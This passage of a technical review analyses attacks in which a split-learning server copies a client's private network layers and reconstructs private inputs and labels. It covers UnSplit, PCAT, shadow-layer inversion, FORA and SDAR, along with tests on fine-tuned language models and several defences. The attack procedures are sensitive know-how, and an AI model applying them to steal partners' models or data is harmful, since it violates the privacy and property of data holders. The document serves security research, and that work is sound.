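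"Depth" seems to count every operation, including those without weights. *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) lists the MNIST result at depth 3 as one client layer and at depth 6 as two. On that reading, depths 1 to 3 are the first convolution, its ReLU and its pooling step, and depth 4 is the second convolution. This matches the table, where accuracy on digits and clothing falls by only a few points up to depth 3 and then drops by 15 points or more. The attack therefore became much less accurate as soon as the client had two layers of weights.

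Gao and Zhang attribute UnSplit's shortcomings to the size of its search, since the server has to find the client's weights and inputs together. Their own attack trains substitute layers on a few labelled examples without guessing the inputs, and it reached 96.79% accuracy on MNIST with two client layers.

Erdoğan and colleagues report the clone's accuracy but not its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original. For MNIST at depth 1, the accuracies of the clone and the original imply that they agree on at least 95% of test images. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 29%, although the true figure is probably higher. By either measure, the clones at shallow cuts are best described as substitutes, since there is no evidence that they match the client's weights or compute the same function on unusual inputs.

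The experiments also test the attack on client layers with fixed weights, either before or after training. During training, the client updates its weights after every batch, so activations from different rounds come from slightly different functions. To fit one clone to many activations, a server would have to account for these changes or wait until training had finished.

### The missing control

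A clone cannot classify anything by itself because its output has to pass through the rest of the network, which the server trained with the client on tens of thousands of images. The accuracy in the table therefore depends on both the clone and the server's layers.

To separate the two, one would measure the accuracy of an untrained clone, with its random starting weights, connected to the same server layers. Erdoğan and colleagues do not report this figure. The attack accounts only for accuracy above that figure, so if random filters already gave 60% on MNIST, the 63.3% at depth 6 would mean that the attack had achieved almost nothing.

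We might expect a low figure because layers from elsewhere usually fail when plugged in unchanged, and the Fashion-MNIST result of 11.54% shows that a poor clone can reduce this network's accuracy to the level of guessing. But neither fact settles the question for MNIST, a much easier task, or for the shallowest cuts, where the server holds nearly all of the network. The control is particularly important because each clone is based on very few private images.

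### What the reconstructed images add

Averaged over the six cuts, the mean squared error between the real and reconstructed images was 0.084 for MNIST, 0.149 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.083 for CIFAR-10. When the client's layers were untrained, the errors were higher, at 0.097, 0.189 and 0.089. Even so, Erdoğan and colleagues show recognisable digits and clothes reconstructed from untrained clients at the shallow cuts, so the client's data is at risk from the first batch.

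The error in the recovered images does not track the quality of the clones. On Fashion-MNIST, the image error fell slightly between depths 3 and 5, from 0.177 to 0.167, while the clone's accuracy fell from 81% to 12%. A clone with the wrong weights can match the observed activations, as in the matrix example, even when the recovered image is roughly correct.

The error measure can also make reconstructions look better than they are, because most of an MNIST image is black background and a reconstruction gets credit for every background pixel it leaves black. Cihangiroglu and colleagues therefore measured the error only on pixels that belong to the digit or garment. The attack recovered visible structure when the network was cut after the first pooling step. When the cut came after the second ReLU, the reconstructions were mostly degraded, and the error on these pixels was about 0.70, where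 missing a fully white stroke gives an error of 1.

Erdoğan and colleagues also compared UnSplit with an earlier attack that assumes a more powerful server, one that can feed images of its choice to the client layers and see the output. The split protocol does not allow such queries. UnSplit relies on knowing the client's architecture instead. To reconstruct inputs equally well, the earlier attack needed 12 queries on MNIST and 42 on CIFAR-10 at depth 1, and about 70 on either dataset at depth 4. On MNIST, UnSplit also did about as well as a hijacking server that had trained for roughly 1,000 rounds.

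### Larger networks and text

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* objects that UnSplit works only on simple networks or datasets. It also argues that letting the server know the client's architecture contradicts the basic principle of split learning, keeping the client's knowledge hidden from the server.

In *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, Yao and Li adapted the attack to text. The client held a public language model's layers up to and including the first transformer layer, and trained them on private text. Gradient steps can't adjust tokens (words or pieces of words) gradually, so the server searched for the vectors that the model uses to represent them, then picked the token whose vector was nearest to each result. Unlike the server in the original attack, it could start its clone from the model's published weights, which was a large advantage.

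In the first training round, when the client's weights were still identical to the published ones, the server recovered 82.57% of the tokens with GPT-2 and between 12% and 44% with five larger models. After the client had updated its weights once, the server recovered 0.415% with GPT-2 and less than 3% with each of the others. Leaving more layers with the client also defeated the attack in the first round, and four transformer layers were enough for GPT-2.

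The collapse after one update is surprising, because the learning rate was only 0.000005 and the weights can hardly have moved. Yao and Li point to dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero during training. When they switched it off, the server again recovered over 80% of tokens with GPT-2 in the second round, and over 50% with another model, OPT. Dropout can't be the full explanation, because it was also active in the first round, when the attack worked. They also point to layer normalisation, because they say it stores averages from the private data, but standard layer normalisation computes new averages for each input.

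These experiments measured how much text the server recovered, not how good its clone was. They still show that the joint search can be fragile, since it failed even when the clone started extremely close to the right weights. They also suggest that the client can't rely on keeping a small weight update secret, because the attack worked again once the randomness was removed.

### Clones under the distance correlation penalty

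Erdoğan and colleagues repeated the attack on clients that trained with the NoPeek penalty, setting its weight α₁ to 0.1 or 1. Each client held three layers and trained for ten passes through the data.

| | Client accuracy | Clone accuracy | Error of reconstructed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no penalty | 98% | 93.75% | 0.065 |
| MNIST, α₁ = 0.1 | 97.42% | 98.50% | 0.083 |
| MNIST, α₁ = 1 | 96.34% | 96.35% | 0.078 |
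| Fashion-MNIST, no penalty | 88% | 81.24% | 0.177 |
| Fashion-MNIST, α₁ = 0.1 | 84.14% | 84.05% | 0.181 |
| Fashion-MNIST, α₁ = 1 | 82.28% | 82.65% | 0.181 |

The penalty made the reconstructed inputs somewhat worse, especially on MNIST, but they were still easy to recognise. It didn't protect the client's layers, since the clones matched the client's accuracy in all four tests and were more accurate than the clones of undefended clients. The penalty settings were mild compared with those Pasquini and colleagues used against hijacking, so the result doesn't show what a much stronger penalty would do.

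In the table, the MNIST clone with α₁ = 0.1 is about one percentage point more accurate than the client it copied. Erdoğan and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness. But MNIST has 10,000 test images, and random variation in which images were chosen would typically account for only about 0.2 points. An imperfect copy would also normally do slightly worse than the original. Differences between training runs could be responsible, or the server's layers may contribute more to the accuracy than the comparison assumes. Measuring the accuracy of an untrained clone would help to decide between these explanations.

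Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested a different defence, in which the client multiplies its activations by a fixed random matrix and sends the server 8 to 32 times fewer numbers. With the cut after the first pooling step, the defence raised the reconstruction error by 27% for digits and about 9% for clothes. The increase was nearly the same at every compression level, which suggests that the mildest level already removed most of what the attack could use. They did not measure the clones' accuracy.

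### Inferring labels from gradients

UnSplit also includes an attack on hidden labels. It applies in a U-shaped split, or when the server has the inputs and the client has only the labels and the last layers. The server knows the architecture of the client's last layers but not their weights.

Let h be the vector that the server sends to the client's last layers, f_top, and let θ be their weights. The server makes a copy, f̃_top, with random weights θ̃. For every possible label y′, it computes the gradient that the copy would produce, and it picks the label whose gradient is closest to the one it received:

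ỹ = argmin over y′ of MSE( ∂L(f̃_top(h), y′)/∂θ̃, ∂L(f_top(h), y)/∂θ )

With ten classes, trying every label takes only ten backward passes per example. Erdoğan and colleagues assume that the client trains on one example at a time. Training on a larger batch would average the gradients for different labels.

When the client had a single last layer, the attack identified every label correctly, because the gradient depends directly on the label. For a layer with weight matrix V, input h and output class probabilities p, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to V is (p − y)hᵀ, where y is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Suppose there are three classes, the layer predicts (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and the second class is correct. Then p − y is (0.3, −0.7, 0.4), and the only negative entry marks the correct class. A copy with random weights might predict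 (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which gives (0.4, −0.7, 0.3) for the second label. The resulting gradient is far closer to the real one than the gradients for the other two labels, so the attack can identify the right label even if the copy's weights don't resemble the client's.

Once the server has the labels, it can train its own version of the last layer in the ordinary way, because it already has the matching vectors h. Erdoğan and colleagues expect this layer to perform as well as the client's, since both get essentially the same training.

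The attack fails if the client holds the last two layers. Gao and Zhang report accuracies of 9.1% on MNIST and 8.1% on CIFAR-10 in that case, no better than guessing. The gradient for the first of these layers passes back through the second, whose weights the server does not know. A copy with random weights changes the gradient differently, so comparing the gradients no longer reveals the label.

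The perfect result for one layer also depends on which gradients the server receives. The formula compares gradients for the hidden layer's own weights, but in the standard protocol the client returns only the gradient with respect to h, which is Vᵀ(p − y). Multiplying by the unknown matrix Vᵀ hides the label even when there is just one layer, and a copy of the layer with random weights could not recover it from a single example.

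*ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021) uses the gradients at the cut to learn the unknown labels and the copy's weights together from many examples. Besides matching the gradients, the attack requires guessed labels that are nearly certain for each example, agree with the copy's predictions, and occur with the right frequencies, which the attacker must know. The conditions on the labels help the search avoid poor solutions, as the smoothness term does for images. The attack recovered labels through hidden parts up to eight layers deep, with up to 99.96% accuracy.

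## Training substitute client layers through the server's own layers

UnSplit looks for layers that reproduce the client's activations, without access to the inputs that produced them. An easier method for a server with a few labelled examples of its own is to attach new client layers to the server layers it already holds, and train the new layers until the combined network gives the right answers. This doesn't require the client's activations.

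### Shadow layers in split inference

He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, used this method as one step in reconstructing inputs. In their setting, a phone or sensor runs the first layers, f₁, and an untrusted cloud server runs the rest, f₂. The weakest of the three kinds of server they consider, the "query-free" one, has only f₂, the activations the device sends, and a labelled dataset of the same kind as the training data. It has no access to the weights of f₁ and cannot run f₁ on inputs of its choice.

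This server first trains shadow layers, f̃₁, on its m labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ):

f̃₁ = argmin over g of (1/m) Σ CrossEntropy( f₂(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

The weights of f₂ stay fixed. The server computes the error at the final output, works backwards through f₂ to the cut, and uses the result to update g. Once it has f̃₁, it takes an activation z from the device and searches for an image x that minimises

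‖f̃₁(x) − z‖² + λ·TV(x)

TV is the smoothness penalty that UnSplit later used. The attack uses the device's activations only in this search, after the shadow layers are trained.

He and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and scored the reconstructed images by structural similarity (SSIM), treating anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable. They also tested it with two servers that had more access. One had the true weights of f₁, and the other could query f₁ and train its shadow layers to match the returned activations. The table gives the scores for servers that had the original training images.

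| Position of the cut | True f₁ known | Shadow trained on queries | Shadow trained through f₂, same architecture | Shadow trained through f₂, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1st convolution | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.742 | 0.643 |
| MNIST, 2nd convolution | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.498 | 0.379 |
| CIFAR-10, 1st convolution | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.910 | 0.634 |
| CIFAR-10, 4th convolution | 0.694 | 0.689 | 0.175 | 0.271 |
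| CIFAR-10, 6th convolution | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.042 | 0.025 |

At the fourth convolution on CIFAR-10, shadow layers trained on queries were almost as useful as the true ones for reconstructing images, but shadow layers trained through f₂ gave unrecognisable images. The query-trained layers were trained to match the device's actual activations, while the others only had to produce correct answers, which evidently left much about f₁ undetermined. He and colleagues do not report how accurately their shadow layers classified images, so it is unclear whether those layers could have replaced the device's.

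### What the server layers determine

Suppose the first server layer computes z₁ − z₂ from two cut activations, and the network classifies a picture as a cat when the result is positive. For a picture of a cat, the client sends (5, 2), which gives 3. A substitute that has learned the same two features in the opposite order sends (2, 5), which gives −3 and the wrong answer. The gradient passed back through the server layer then pushes the substitute towards the client's order. Training through f₂ therefore solves the coordinate problem that prevents people from using layers from elsewhere.

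If the server layer outputs 3 for both the client's (5, 2) and a substitute's (4, 1), training does not correct the substitute. The difference is harmless for classification, but it matters for reconstructing inputs, because the search for the input compares the substitute's activations directly with the client's. This may explain why shadow layers could fail at reconstruction and still work well as a replacement for the client's layers.

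Using the server's own layers also leaves the attacker far fewer weights to learn. Gao and Zhang tested their attack, *PCAT*, on VGG16, an image classifier with 14.6 million weights. If the client holds the first two blocks of a standard VGG16, its four convolutions contain about 260,000 of those weights, or less than 2%. The server already has the other 98%, which it trained on the client's data, so it doesn't have to learn them from its few images.

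### PCAT after training

PCAT stands for "pseudo-client attack". The attacker is the server in split training, and its main goal is to run the finished model without the client. Gao and Zhang give a commercial motive. If a company with computing power and a company with data train a model together and share the revenue, the company with computing power could copy the other's layers and keep all the revenue.

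The server follows the protocol throughout. It knows the task and the input format, and it has a small labelled dataset, but it does not know the client's architecture. Gao and Zhang also assume that both sides use the same optimiser, which they describe as the default in split learning.

In the simpler version, Vanilla-PCAT, the server waits until training is over. It then freezes f₂ and trains a randomly initialized substitute, f̃₁, on the server's own examples so that f₂(f̃₁(x)) gives the correct label.

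This objective is the same as in the 2019 shadow-layer attack, which also froze the server's layers and needed labelled data. He and colleagues had already tested a server that knew neither the training images nor the architecture. Gao and Zhang cite that work for its attacks on inputs, but they present PCAT as the first attack in which a passive server copies the client's function without knowing anything about its model. For Vanilla-PCAT, that claim holds only in a narrow sense, because the procedure was already four years old. Gao and Zhang were the first of the two groups to measure how well the substitute performed the task, and they showed that a handful of images per class could be enough.

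### PCAT during training

In the full version of PCAT, the server trains its substitute f̃₁ while split training is still going on, so that the substitute develops together with the real client layers. One round goes as follows.

1. The client sends the activations z = f₁(x_priv) and the labels y, as usual.
2. The server picks examples x_s from its own dataset with the same labels, and computes z̃ = f̃₁(x_s).
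3. It runs z and z̃ separately through f₂ and computes a loss for each.
4. From the loss for z, it computes the updates to f₂ and the cut gradients for the client, exactly as an honest server would.
5. From the loss for z̃, it works back through f₂ and updates f̃₁ alone.

The server never updates f₂ on its own examples, so the client receives the same gradients it would without the attack. The detectors that catch feature-space hijacking cannot detect this attack, because they all check for manipulated gradients.

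The substitute's updates depend only on the server's examples, the labels and the current weights of f₂. A server that saved copies of its own layers and the order of the labels could therefore run the full attack after training ended, even if it hadn't planned to while the client was connected. Saving f₂ after every batch would take a lot of storage, however.

Picking examples with matching labels in step 2 is called label alignment. Gao and Zhang suggest that it makes the two sets of gradients more alike, so that f₂ and the substitute develop in compatible directions. On MNIST with 25 images per class, the substitute's accuracy was 1.09 percentage points below the original's with alignment and 1.95 points below without it. On CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class, the gaps were 6.01 points with alignment and 9.06 without. The attack does not require alignment, which matters for U-shaped splits,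 where the server doesn't see the labels.

The server can also skip the first few batches, because f₂ starts with random weights and is of little use for training the substitute at that stage. With one image per digit on MNIST, starting at the 100th batch raised the final accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05%. Gao and Zhang recommend starting when the original network's accuracy begins to rise. If the server waits much longer, it misses some intermediate versions of f₂, though even a badly timed start gave better results than Vanilla-PCAT.

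### Why the intermediate versions help

Gao and Zhang first noticed the benefit of early copying in a simpler setting, where an attacker with 100 images copies a complete MNIST classifier by training on its output probabilities. Training on the correct labels alone gave 73.52% accuracy. Learning from the finished classifier gave 82.06%, and learning from it while it was still training gave 88.44%, compared with 98.82% for the original classifier.

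The split version used only 10 images, one per digit. Training alone gave 51.33%, Vanilla-PCAT gave 83.05%, and full PCAT gave 90.7%. A server that held the later layers thus did better with 10 images than the other attacker did with 100, even though that attacker could see the complete model's outputs.

Gao and Zhang attribute the improvement to the changing server layers, which they say guide the substitute towards the client's activations. In support, they measured the distance between the two sets of activations and found it was smaller with full PCAT than with Vanilla-PCAT. The experiments do not distinguish this explanation from another that fits the same results. A network trained on 10 images can easily memorise them, and training the substitute to work with thousands of slightly different versions of f₂ may make memorising harder.

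### Accuracy compared with training alone

UnSplit's results lacked a control to show how much of a clone's accuracy came from the attack. Gao and Zhang include one by training a complete network on the server's small dataset, without using the trained server layers, and comparing it with the attack on the same data.

The victim models were LeNet-5, a small classifier, on MNIST; VGG16 on CIFAR-10; and MobileNet, a network designed for phones, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The client held two "layers" of each model, where a layer is a group of operations, such as two convolutions and a pooling step in VGG16.

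| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's images per class | 5 | 250 | 10 |
| Training alone | 63.38% | 74.16% | 13.62% |
| Vanilla-PCAT | 91.67% | 85.62% | 69.8% |
| Full PCAT | 96.89% | 89.48% | 73.46% |
| Original network | 99% | 93.2% | about 80% |

Full PCAT closed 94% of the gap between training alone and the original network on MNIST, about 80% on CIFAR-10 and about 90% on Tiny ImageNet. Vanilla-PCAT achieved most of that improvement, so the attack gains more from the finished server layers than from their training history.

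The amount of data the server needs varies widely between datasets. In the table, the server had 50 images for MNIST, about 0.1% of the client's 54,000, but 2,500 for CIFAR-10, more than 5% of the client's 45,000. With only 10 images per class, PCAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 49.03%. On Tiny ImageNet, PCAT reached 45.40% with one image per class, more than three times what training alone achieved with ten.

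The control probably exaggerates the benefit for Tiny ImageNet because it starts from random weights, and a large network is unlikely to learn 200 classes that way from 2,000 pictures. A real server without access to the client could start from a public model already trained on photographs, which would very likely beat 13.62%. Training from random weights is a fairer comparison for medical scans or company records, where public models may be less useful.

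Gao and Zhang report accuracy but not fidelity. The accuracies imply that the substitute and the original agree on at least 96% of test images for MNIST, 83% for CIFAR-10 and 54% for Tiny ImageNet. Actual agreement is probably higher, because both networks use the same server layers and so are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

### Deeper cuts and different architectures

The attack became less accurate as the client held more of the network. With MobileNet cut at four successively deeper points, the substitute's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 79.01%, 78.23%, 75.33% and 68.63%. The decline was small through the third cut, where the client already held one convolution and five further blocks of layers.

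As the cut moves deeper, the client has more weights for the server to learn, and the server has fewer trained layers to guide the learning. In another experiment, Gao and Zhang tested the first change separately by adding blocks to the client without taking any away from the server. The substitute's accuracy barely changed, from 74.52% to 74.75%. When they gave the client's existing blocks more weights instead, it fell only to 73.70%. Making the client layers bigger therefore seems to offer little protection unless the server also loses some of its own layers. A server left with only the final layer would be almost in the position of training alone.

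The server must choose an architecture for its substitute, but a wrong choice does not always weaken the attack much. On MNIST with five images per class, a substitute with the client's own architecture reached 97.17%, a more complex one reached 97.13%, and a simpler one reached only 73.60%. On CIFAR-10, the same three designs reached 88.90%, 88.35% and 87.54%, and a substitute built from a different kind of component, the residual block, reached 84.96%. A server that doesn't know the client's architecture should therefore prefer a larger network. Keeping the architecture secret protects the client much less against PCAT than against UnSplit, which requires it.

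### Missing classes and unfamiliar images

Gao and Zhang removed the digit 3 from the server's MNIST data and the deer from its CIFAR-10 data. A network trained alone could not recognise the missing class at all. Vanilla-PCAT recognised 78.91% of the 3s and 51.5% of the deer, and full PCAT recognised 94.95% and 70.2%. The original network recognised 99.11% and 95.2%.

The substitute was never trained on a 3, but the server layers, f₂, had learned from the client's data which combinations of strokes make one. Once the substitute had learned from other digits to encode strokes in the form that f₂ takes as input, f₂ could recognise the new combination. Even with four digits missing, PCAT's overall accuracy on MNIST stayed above 90%. This is strong evidence that the attack transfers knowledge from the client's data, since the server had no examples of the missing digits.

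In most of these experiments, the server's examples came from the client's private training set. *PCAT* describes them as data that a server could collect from public sources, but a server would not normally have any of the client's records. The overlap seems unimportant, at least on MNIST, where PCAT reached 98.01% with 10 images per digit that the client did not have, slightly better than with 25 per digit from the client's own set.

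Gao and Zhang found that the substitute became less accurate as the server's images became less similar to the client's. They gave the server ImageNet photographs in the same ten categories as CIFAR-10, either alone or mixed with CIFAR-10 images. The substitute learns to convert the server's images into activations that f₂ can use, and it may convert other images badly. Replacing a hospital's layers would therefore call for scans from similar machines, and even a small collection might be hard to find for a rare condition.

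### U-shaped splits and private inputs

In a U-shaped split, PCAT trains two substitutes together, one for the client's first layers and one for its last, and computes the loss with the server's own labels. With the first two and last two layers on the client, the attack reached 72.30% accuracy on MNIST with one image per digit and 96.98% with 25. It reached 90.77% with one image per digit in a two-part split, so keeping the last layers on the client protects the client better when the server has very little data.

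On CIFAR-10 with 250 images per class, the attack on the U-shaped split reached 93.28% accuracy, compared with 89.42% for a two-part split with the same amount of data and 93.2% for the original two-part network. A server that holds fewer layers and sees no labels should not do better, so the higher figure may come from a different victim network or random variation between runs.

The server can also use the substitute for the last layers to guess the client's labels. It passes the client's activations through its own layers and the substitute, and takes the prediction as the label. When the client held the last two layers, these guesses were right for 96.58% of examples on MNIST and 92.57% on CIFAR-10, while UnSplit's gradient comparison had done no better than chance. When the client held only the last layer, PCAT's accuracy was 98.82% on MNIST and 93.42% on CIFAR-10, below UnSplit's perfect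 score. Because PCAT's labels are predictions, they will tend to be wrong on examples that the copied model gets wrong.

To reconstruct inputs, the server passes its own images through the substitute and trains another network to turn the resulting activations back into images. It applies this network to the client's activations, then adjusts each reconstructed image until the substitute's output matches what the client sent. Gao and Zhang obtained clearer CIFAR-10 images than UnSplit did, and could reconstruct classes missing from the server's data. The server needs the client's activations for this step, though not for copying the model's function.

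### The comparison with UnSplit

In Gao and Zhang's table comparing the two attacks, PCAT does better in every comparison. The original networks differed, so the loss in accuracy is more informative than the accuracy itself.

| | UnSplit: original → clone | Loss | PCAT: original → substitute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one client layer | 98% → 93.75% | 4.3 points | 99% → 98.75% | 0.3 points |
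| MNIST, two client layers | 98% → 63.3% | 34.7 points | 99% → 96.79% | 2.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, one client layer | 71% → 43.69% | 27.3 points | 93.2% → 91.10% | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, two client layers | 71% → 22.12% | 48.9 points | 93.2% → 78.57% | 14.6 points |

All four UnSplit figures match results that Erdoğan and colleagues reported for their own networks, at depths 3 and 6 on MNIST and depths 4 and 8 on CIFAR-10. Gao and Zhang therefore seem to have copied the numbers instead of running UnSplit on their own victim models. In their introduction, they describe the 22.1% as a result for VGG16, but Erdoğan and colleagues attacked a smaller network with six convolutions.

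UnSplit's depth seems to count every operation. If so, its depths 4 and 8 on CIFAR-10 correspond to two and four convolutions, the same numbers as in one and two of Gao and Zhang's VGG16 layers. The table would then match the amount of hidden computation reasonably well, although its row labels are confusing. If the labels did measure depth in the same way, the different depths would favour PCAT, since UnSplit's clones were much better at depth 1.

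The CIFAR-10 rows still compare attacks on very different networks, so they can't show how much better PCAT is. The MNIST rows are more reliable because both victims were small networks with two convolutions and similar accuracy. On MNIST, PCAT's advantage with two client layers is too large to be explained by the choice of victim.

PCAT also needs labelled data, which UnSplit does not. Training on 50 labelled digits alone gave 63.38% accuracy, almost exactly what UnSplit achieved against two client layers, so the data is very useful by itself. UnSplit remains relevant for a server that can't get labelled examples.

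Gao and Zhang also argue that PCAT needs less computation. Their formulas imply that copying LeNet-5 with 50 images takes roughly a tenth of the computation of UnSplit. That estimate assumes that UnSplit processes all 54,000 private images 20 times, but Erdoğan and colleagues built each clone from ten images. UnSplit may well need less computation than PCAT when the goal is only to copy the model.

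### Why three defences changed little

Gao and Zhang tested PCAT against the distance correlation penalty, noise in the gradients and noise in the activations. The table shows selected settings. The amount of server data differs between the tests, so the gaps are comparable only within each test.

| | Original network | PCAT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no penalty | 99.00% | 98.01% | 1.0 |
| MNIST, penalty weight 0.8 | 94.33% | 92.55% | 1.8 |
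| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 93.20% | 82.77% | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10, penalty weight 0.2 | 78.64% | 64.42% | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-10, penalty weight 0.6 | 62.61% | 55.13% | 7.5 |
| MNIST, no gradient noise | 99.00% | 97.31% | 1.7 |
| MNIST, strongest gradient noise | 84.71% | 80.84% | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, no gradient noise | 93.20% | 86.50% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest gradient noise | 73.17% | 68.34% | 4.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, no activation noise | 80.28% | 74.52% | 5.8 |
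| Tiny ImageNet, strongest activation noise | 80.07% | 79.45% | 0.6 |

The distance correlation penalty makes activations less similar to inputs, but the server must still be able to classify them. f₂ learns to classify activations in whatever form they take, and the substitute learns that form from f₂. Gao and Zhang write that the gap under the penalty stayed between 0.99 and 3.57 points, but that range holds only for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the gap ranged from about 7.5 to 14.2 points. At one setting, the penalty widened the CIFAR-10 gap by almost 4 points, but it also lowered the client's own accuracy by nearly 15 points.

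In the gradient noise test, the client adds differential-privacy noise to the gradients it receives. This protects individual records, but PCAT copies the network's general ability to do its task. If the network still works despite the noise, f₂ still contains the information PCAT needs to train the substitute client layers. The strongest noise degraded the stolen model mainly because it degraded the original model too.

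Noise in the activations helped the attack. With stronger noise, the gap on Tiny ImageNet shrank from 5.8 points to 0.6, while the original network's accuracy hardly changed. The noise did protect the inputs, raising the error of the reconstructed images about tenfold, from 0.036 to 0.369. Gao and Zhang suggest that noise slows the original network's learning and lets the substitute catch up. Training on noisy activations may also make f₂ less sensitive to small departures from the client's exact output, including those produced by an imperfect substitute.

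The same distinction applies to defences for split inference. In *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, He, Zhang and Lee protected inputs by having the device set a random share of its activations to zero. On MNIST, this made reconstructed images unrecognisable while accuracy stayed above 95%, and on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points. They tested the defence against a server that already had f₁ and was trying to recover the inputs. If a device adopted this defence only after training, f₂ would stay the same, so a server could train shadow layers as before.

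A defence against PCAT would have to reduce what the server's layers reveal about their expected input, or leave fewer layers with the server. *Functionality and Data Stealing by Pseudo-Client Attack and Target Defenses* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explores new defences designed for this attack and improves the attack to counter them.

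## Matching substitute client layers to observed activations

PCAT's substitute only has to lead the server's layers to the right answers, so its activations can differ from the client's. The server also receives the client's real activations with every batch, and two passive attacks use these as a much more detailed target. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* introduced FORA, the feature-oriented reconstruction attack. Zhu, Luo and colleagues introduced SDAR, or simulator decoding with adversarial regularization, in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2025).

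In both attacks, the server runs auxiliary images through its substitute layers and trains those layers until their activations resemble the client's. Both use a discriminator, as feature-space hijacking does, but here the server adjusts its own layers and returns correct gradients to the client. As in PCAT, the server aims to reconstruct private inputs with a decoder trained on the substitute's activations. This works only if the substitute and the client produce similar activations for the same image.

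### Why a matching distribution is not enough

As in hijacking, the server lacks the private images, so it can only compare the collection of activations from the client with the collection its substitute f̃₁ produces from different images.

Suppose images differ only in brightness, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The client's layers send the brightness unchanged, and the server's layers output "dark" for values below 2.5 and "bright" for values above.

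| | Activations for images 1, 2, 3, 4 | Same distribution as the client's? | Right answers through the server's layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 1, 2, 3, 4 | – | yes |
| Substitute A | 4, 3, 2, 1 | yes | no |
| Substitute B | 2, 1, 4, 3 | yes | yes |
| Substitute C | 0, 0, 9, 9 | no | yes |

Substitute A produces each value exactly as often as the client does, so no discriminator can distinguish its outputs from the client's. But a decoder trained on it would reconstruct the client's images as negatives. Checking against the labels would reveal the error, because the server's layers would classify the darkest image as bright. Substitute C leads to the correct labels, so it would pass PCAT's test, but a discriminator would easily distinguish its outputs from the client's. Substitute B passes both tests, yet it produces the wrong value for every image.

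There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four images. Matching only the distribution of activations allows all 24, using the labels as well leaves 4, and matching the activations image by image leaves only the client's own assignment. In a U-shaped split, the server also has to learn the last layer. If that layer can reverse the meaning of high and low values, matching the distribution and using the labels leaves 8 assignments instead of 4.

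Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, study the same problem in image translation, where a network learns to convert one kind of picture into another from two unmatched collections. If x follows a bell curve with mean μ, the map m(x) = 2μ − x leaves the distribution unchanged, so f(x) and f(m(x)) have the same distribution for any f. Such maps exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions, so a network trained only to match distributions can learn f(m(x)) instead of f(x). Translation networks have made this mistake in practice, turning a handwritten 7 into a different digit when they should have rotated it.

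Matching the distributions separately for each label rules out many of these maps. According to *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025), matching enough groups can determine the right map if the groups differ sufficiently. Shrestha and colleagues proved that a single matched pair is enough if each input feature affects a suitably distinctive set of outputs. These results assume that the map is invertible and that the two collections correspond exactly. Client layers are often not invertible, and a server's auxiliary images rarely match the private images' distribution exactly, so the theorems don't guarantee that either attack will find the client's function.

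### FORA: matching without labels

FORA's server needs unlabelled images of the same general kind as the client's. It needs to know the size of the activations it receives, but not the task or the client's architecture.

Its discriminator D estimates the probability that a vector came from the client. The server trains D to reduce

L_D = log(1 − D(f₁(x_priv))) + log D(f̃₁(x_aux))

and trains the substitute to reduce L_DISC + L_MMD, where

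L_DISC = log(1 − D(f̃₁(x_aux)))

L_DISC falls as D mistakes the substitute's activations for the client's. L_MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two collections directly. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a function that is large when two vectors are close together. In its usual squared form, it is

average k(z, z′) + average k(z̃, z̃′) − 2 · average k(z, z̃)

Here z and z′ are client activations, and z̃ and z̃′ are the substitute's. The result is zero when the two collections are the same. FORA uses a weighted mix of several kernels.

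Swapping activations between the substitute's images changes neither loss, so neither would rule out substitute A or B. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports no tests of each loss alone, so their separate contributions are unclear.

The server trains f̃₁ throughout split training. After split training ends, it trains the decoder on the auxiliary images and applies it to the client's activations from the final round. The losses don't use the labels or the server's own layers, so the attack works the same way in a U-shaped split.

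### SDAR: adding the server's layers and the labels

In SDAR, the server needs labelled images but no private ones. Zhu and colleagues first assumed that the server knew the client's architecture, then repeated the attack with a server that knew only the sizes of the client's input and output.

Zhu and colleagues began without discriminators, a setup close to PCAT. On CIFAR-10, the substitute's classification loss on auxiliary images fell about as low as the client's on private images, but the decoder reconstructed the client's images poorly. In presenting the work, they attributed this partly to the freedom that substitute C illustrates.

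SDAR therefore adds a discriminator d₁ for activations. The server trains its substitute to reduce

L_sub = CE( f₂(f̃₁(x_aux)), y_aux ) + λ₁ · BCE( d₁(f̃₁(x_aux)), 1 )

CE is the classification loss, with the server's layers f₂ held fixed. BCE(p, 1) is −log p, which is small when d₁ believes that the vector came from the client. BCE(p, 0) is −log(1 − p), and d₁ learns by reducing

L_d₁ = BCE( d₁(f̃₁(x_aux)), 0 ) + BCE( d₁(f₁(x_priv)), 1 )

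With λ₁ = 0.02, a discriminator reduced to guessing adds only about 0.014 to the substitute's loss.

A second discriminator, d₂, learns to distinguish real auxiliary images from reconstructions of private ones. The decoder G learns to fool it while also inverting the substitute:

L_G = MSE( x_aux, G(f̃₁(x_aux)) ) + λ₂ · BCE( d₂(G(f₁(x_priv))), 1 )

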